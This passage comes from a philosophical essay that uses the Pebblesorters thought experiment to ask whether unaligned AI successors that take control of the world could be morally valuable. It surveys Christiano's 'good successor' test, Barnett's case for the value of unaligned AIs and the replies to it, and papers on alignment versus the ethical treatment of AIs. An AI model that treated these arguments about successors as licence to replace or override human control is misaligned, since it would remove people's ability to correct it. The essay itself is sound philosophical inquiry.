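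The outsider can also tell Biko that he made a mistake, just as someone who finds chess boring can point out a blunder. Biko wanted his heap of 91, but he would have rejected it if he had understood what he was looking for. Judging an agent by its own ideals therefore doesn't mean approving of whatever it makes.

One reader of the story objected that rational sorters would notice that they had no non-arbitrary reason to sort pebbles and give it up, as people sometimes do with stamp collecting. But someone who gives up stamps has usually stopped getting something else from them, such as pleasure or company, whereas the sorters want correct heaps for their own sake. If they asked us for a non-arbitrary reason to care about happiness, we would probably end up saying that happiness just is good. A value realist can hold that we are right about happiness and they are wrong about pebbles, but a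 sorter could claim the reverse just as confidently.

The sorters also believe that "smarter minds equal smarter heaps", because their nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, make only heaps of 2 or 3 and the occasional stupid heap of 9, and fish make none at all. They see no reason for the trend to break. We can easily see that a very intelligent machine might work out exactly which heaps the sorters wanted and have no interest in building any. It is harder to notice that we make the same assumption as the sorters if we expect very intelligent aliens to be kind.

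### Does it matter that the sorters want it?

Even if the heaps are worthless, it may be good for the sorters to get what they want. A mother might cross town to find the one football card her son is missing. She sees no value in the card, but she thinks it matters that he gets it.

Treating the sorters like the boy assumes that they have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake. A chess program has a goal in some sense, but few people think they ought to let it win. On some views only beings that can feel have moral status, while on others having preferences is enough.

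We also have to decide whether a satisfied preference is valuable when nobody feels satisfied. Suppose a sorter dies with a heap of 96 pebbles, and the next day a landslide adds one more. The heap is now the one she wanted, but it is hard to see how she is better off. If we say that only felt satisfaction counts, we avoid this problem but stop taking her preference at face value. We would then be just as pleased if a drug gave her the same feeling, but she would be appalled, because she wanted a correct heap, not the feeling of having made one.

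Most people would also want to exclude some preferences. A commenter on a related essay asked whether we would value an agent that wanted to suffer as much as possible, or one that acted purely from hatred. If we refuse to count those preferences even when the agent holds them sincerely, we are no longer judging by the agent's ideals alone.

Someone can respect an agent without valuing what it makes. In another essay, Carlsmith suggests that a nice person who woke up in an alien civilisation wouldn't start by killing everyone, even if the aliens wanted quite different things and he was strong enough to get away with it. Such a person could leave the sorters in peace and still think that heaps are a poor use of a planet. But this kind of respect is easiest to justify for agents who already exist, because if Carlsmith never creates the sorters, he disrupts nobody's plans.

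### Which successors would be good?

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked a practical version of this question. Suppose people build unaligned AI systems, which aren't trying to do what people want, and these systems spread through the universe and achieve their goals. Which of them should we be happy about? *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 essay written partly with language models, describes Christiano's topic as whether such an AI might be morally valuable "by its own and even by our lights".

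Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. When he had to guess, he thought unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to build an aligned one. He added that more thought could lower this figure to 0% or raise it above 90%.

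He suspects that people who would be happy with any AI descendants think of them as children. He thinks corporations would be just as accurate a comparison. In that case, the universe might fill up with automated versions of PepsiCo, each pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. That could conceivably be valuable, but it isn't obviously so.

Christiano also warns against confusing the question of whether people could mistreat an AI with the question of whether they should be glad if it gets what it wants. A compassionate person might start by arguing that we should care about an AI's welfare and end up thinking that we should welcome whatever it chooses to do. This mistake could be especially tempting because companies will be able to design AIs to seem sympathetic. Christiano acknowledges the opposite danger too, that people will be cruel to creatures that deserve their sympathy.

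When a reader suggested studying consciousness to estimate how much good experience different futures would contain, Christiano replied that a successor's preferences seemed "way more important than its experience". An agent that controls the universe will use its resources to get what it wants, and its own experiences may be a tiny part of the result. Even if it wanted to fill the universe with objects that happened to be conscious and enjoy themselves, he would expect little valuable experience, because nobody would be designing the objects to produce it.

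This is persuasive if a single agent with clear goals takes control. The reader answered that the future might instead belong to a large society of artificial creatures with muddled preferences and good lives. Their lives might then make up most of what happened, and their experiences would matter a great deal.

### Giving the keys to a simulated civilisation

Christiano thinks that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he supports this with a thought experiment. People simulate Earth, restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation. Shortly before this civilisation reaches our level of maturity, they show it the real world and give it control. He admits that this would be a hopeless way to build an AI.

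He argues for doing it by starting from the golden rule. If the simulated people came about in much the same way as we did, we would want them to do the same for us were our positions reversed. If every civilisation followed this plan, each would lose its own world and gain another, which he thinks is much better than each accepting a 10% risk of extinction.

But a selfish civilisation could accept someone else's world and keep its own. Christiano therefore suggests first testing whether the simulated people would hand over control in the same situation. A commenter added that the simulated people would also need to test whoever came after them, since a civilisation that gave its world to anyone who asked would be no better than a random successor. Christiano, who calls the whole proposal "completely insane", also suggests that we might be the simulated people, in which case we could pass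 the test by being nice.

Another commenter objected that anyone willing to hand the universe to this civilisation must be hoping that it has roughly our values. On this view, we approve of it because it is aligned, whether or not anybody designed it to be. A different reader replied that Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly. On his definition, an assistant who buys you apples because he thinks you like them is aligned even if you wanted oranges, since he was trying to do what you wanted. A simulated civilisation might want much the same things as we do without ever trying to do what we want.

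This answers the objection about the word, but the commenter still seems right that we are judging the civilisation by our own ideals. We chose the test because we admire fairness. The test is also quite narrow, since a civilisation of Pebblesorters could pass it by being fair to other civilisations and still spend the next billion years piling up pebbles.

How much would a good successor need to share with us? Christiano doubts that it would matter if simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones. One reader suggested asking whether we could imagine wanting what the successor wants if only inessential facts about us changed. Carlsmith could easily imagine preferring kittens to puppies, but he would find it harder to say whether he could come to care only about prime heaps without changing anything essential. The reader had no full account of which facts are essential.

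Christiano thinks people should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if they knew how to build a successor that was probably good, because having an aligned AI would let them take longer to decide.

### Happy makers of paperclips

In 2024, Matthew Barnett argued that unaligned AIs may have more moral value than people usually assume. One of the moral perspectives he considers is total utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise the sum of everyone's well-being. He thinks it is unclear, on that view, whether aligning AIs with human preferences would make the future better.

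Barnett compares an AI's desire to make a paperclip with a person's desire for a luxury watch. Neither object seems to matter much, but the person enjoys getting the watch, and the AI might enjoy making the paperclip. He suspects consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds. Many people think octopuses and humans are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. This suggests that consciousness evolved at least twice. The octopus case is weaker evidence about AIs, since octopuses and humans both have nervous systems and bodies they need to keep alive.

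He also doubts that human preferences are a good guide to maximising well-being. Few people are utilitarians, and he thinks that when humans create other conscious creatures, it is most often to use them, for example as meat. AIs that learned from human writing would probably pick up many human ideas about what matters, so he doesn't expect their goals to be random.

Barnett thinks that human extinction would be terrible, mainly because everyone then alive would die, and that aligned AIs would clearly be better for people living now. He doubts whether an impartial observer who added up all the well-being would prefer a future shaped by human values, but he doesn't conclude that it would be fine for AIs to replace us.

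### What would they choose after reflection?

One critic replied that Barnett had focused on the wrong source of value. Barnett had concentrated on the well-being that people and AIs get from consumption, but the critic expected nearly all future value to come from agents deliberately trying to create it. To use invented numbers, suppose a computer produces 1 unit of well-being as a by-product of other work, but 100 units if somebody uses it to create good lives. If only one computer in ten is used to create good lives, it still produces 100 of the ten computers' 109 units, or about 92%.

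On this view, what people or AIs want now matters much less than what they would choose after thinking for a very long time, with advice from much more intelligent minds. The critic expected thoughtful humans to end up fairly close to his own views, and AIs to end up further away because their training would give them odd and complicated values. Even if humans and AIs both set out to create good experiences, they could disagree about what a good experience was, and each might think the other was getting less than a hundredth of the possible value from the same computers.

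He also argued that the altruists wouldn't need to be a majority. If 90% of people mainly wanted status, they might spend their money on land on Earth or the most impressive stars, and the other 10% could buy the computers cheaply.

Barnett asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to reflect in this way. He also pointed out that an AI that made itself happy for selfish reasons would be just as happy as one created by an altruist. The critic answered that selfish agents would create far fewer happy beings.

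Another critic offered a simple model. Imagine a million sets of values that an agent with human moral concepts could hold, one of which is the critic's own. Humans hold 1,000 of these sets, including his. If an aligned AI gives them equal weight, his values get 1/1,000 of the weight. An unaligned AI holds S sets picked at random from the million. The chance that his is among them is S/1,000,000, and it would then get 1/S of the weight, so on average it gets

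S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

By his standards, the aligned AI is a thousand times better. But this depends on where the AI's values come from. If it had picked its S sets from the 1,000 that humans hold, perhaps because it learned them from human writing, the same calculation would give 1/1,000, and the advantage would disappear.

Barnett replied that future generations of humans will also replace us and may have different values. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so a utilitarian can't assume that her great-grandchildren will agree with her. The critic said he would be sorry if they came to glorify war and slavery, but he expected to have more in common with them than with an unaligned AI.

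They partly disagree about facts, such as how closely AIs will resemble the people whose writing they learned from. But they also seem to use different standards. Barnett's argument is mainly about total well-being, whoever has it. The first critic wrote that he ultimately cares about what he would endorse on reflection, not a simplified version of utilitarianism. Even if they agreed about everything an AI would do, they might still disagree about how good it was.

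Another commenter suggested keeping humans in charge because they could hand control to AIs later if that turned out to be better. Barnett thinks this isn't neutral, since it lets the human species make the final decision, and people alive now will go on dying while it decides. Keeping the choice open is also useful only to the extent that the people making it are likely to choose well.

### Why human preferences?

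In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) argue that it is "far from obvious" that AIs should follow human preferences, since some humans are sadists and humanity has a poor moral record. Their alternatives include following the preferences of every being with moral status, the result of a referendum, or whatever the true moral theory endorses. Consulting every being with moral status would give the sorters a say if they qualified. The true moral theory would provide an independent standard, but someone would still have to discover it.

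Using fully informed human preferences might correct our factual mistakes, but Dale and Saad raise the worry that we may still lack good reason to trust our values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe this. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection resembles the pill because it gave us values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

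An argument of this kind might target only our belief that humans matter more than other beings. If it succeeded, we would lose our reason for ranking humans above AIs without gaining a reason to rank them equally. Dale and Saad describe this as a gap we may need to fill before deciding what AIs should do. The argument could also apply to the sorters. If sorters who loved prime heaps had once found mates more easily, their love of primes would be no better supported than our fondness for each other.

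An argument that debunked all our values would be even more troubling. Telling an AI to follow the true moral theory wouldn't avoid the problem, because the decision to follow that theory is itself a value judgement and would be debunked too. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, but they think one can matter even to people who don't accept it. An engineer whose values were correct would still have reason to hesitate before building them into an AI if misleading evidence suggested that evolution had debunked them. How much she should worry also depends on the size of the suspected error, because following human values that are only slightly off might still produce a tolerable world.

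A subjectivist can avoid the demand to track independent truths by holding, as Street does, that moral facts depend on our attitudes. But creatures with a different evolutionary history would then have different moral facts. The sorters might have moral facts about pebbles, and we would still have to ask whose attitudes to use.

Creating only agents that share our ideals might avoid the conflict, but *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that this isn't so simple if the agents matter morally. Unaligned AIs could threaten humanity, but people could mistreat AIs while trying to prevent this, and the paper concludes that avoiding both dangers would be extremely hard. For example, it mentions that we might owe AIs with moral status some freedom to determine their own values. If the same is true of the sorters, we might wrong them by making them love puppies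 instead.

### A planet for puppies or Pebblesorters

Suppose Carlsmith has an empty planet and can put either 1,000 happy puppies or 1,000 Pebblesorters on it. He knows the Pebblesorters will spend their lives building heaps and plan to start with a heap of 1,957 pebbles.

By the sorters' idealised preferences, he should choose the sorters over the puppies, but the sorters should abandon the heap of 1,957. Sending machines that built correct heaps faster might satisfy those preferences even better, because the sorters want correct heaps and may not care whether any sorter is there to enjoy them. Someone who wants the sorters to be happy should therefore be careful about using this standard.

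The heaps are probably worthless by Carlsmith's own idealised preferences, since he already understands them completely. But a fully informed Carlsmith would also know what it was like to be a sorter, if it is like anything. He might give the sorters the planet for their sake, just as the mother buys the football card for her son's sake.

To use an independent standard, Carlsmith has to estimate what is really valuable. Suppose he starts by assuming that only felt satisfaction counts and that he can measure it on one scale. Each puppy gets 5 units from its life and each sorter gets 6. The table shows what happens as he revises his assumptions one at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

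| Assumption | Sorters | Puppies | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sorters certainly feel satisfaction | 6,000 | 5,000 | Starting point |
| There is only a 70% chance that they feel anything | 4,200 | 5,000 | A belief about the facts |
| If they feel nothing, their satisfied preferences still count half as much | 5,100 | 5,000 | A view about moral status |
| Satisfaction from something pointless is worth 10% less | 4,590 | 5,000 | A view about final value |

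His choice changes with every row. Two people who disagreed about the 70% could in principle settle it by learning more about the sorters' minds, though perhaps nobody knows how to do this yet. If they disagreed about whether unfelt preferences count, they could know everything about those minds and still disagree, because they would be arguing about what gives a being moral status. They could also agree that the sorters have the same moral status as people, but disagree about whether it is worse to be happy about pebbles than about friends.

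An idealising subjectivist could use the same table by reading the weights as the ones a fully informed Carlsmith would choose. The sorters could use it too, but they would want to add a column for the number of correct heaps. Carlsmith could persuade them to give up the heap of 1,957 by showing them that the number equals 19 × 103, but he has no similar proof that their column should be left out.
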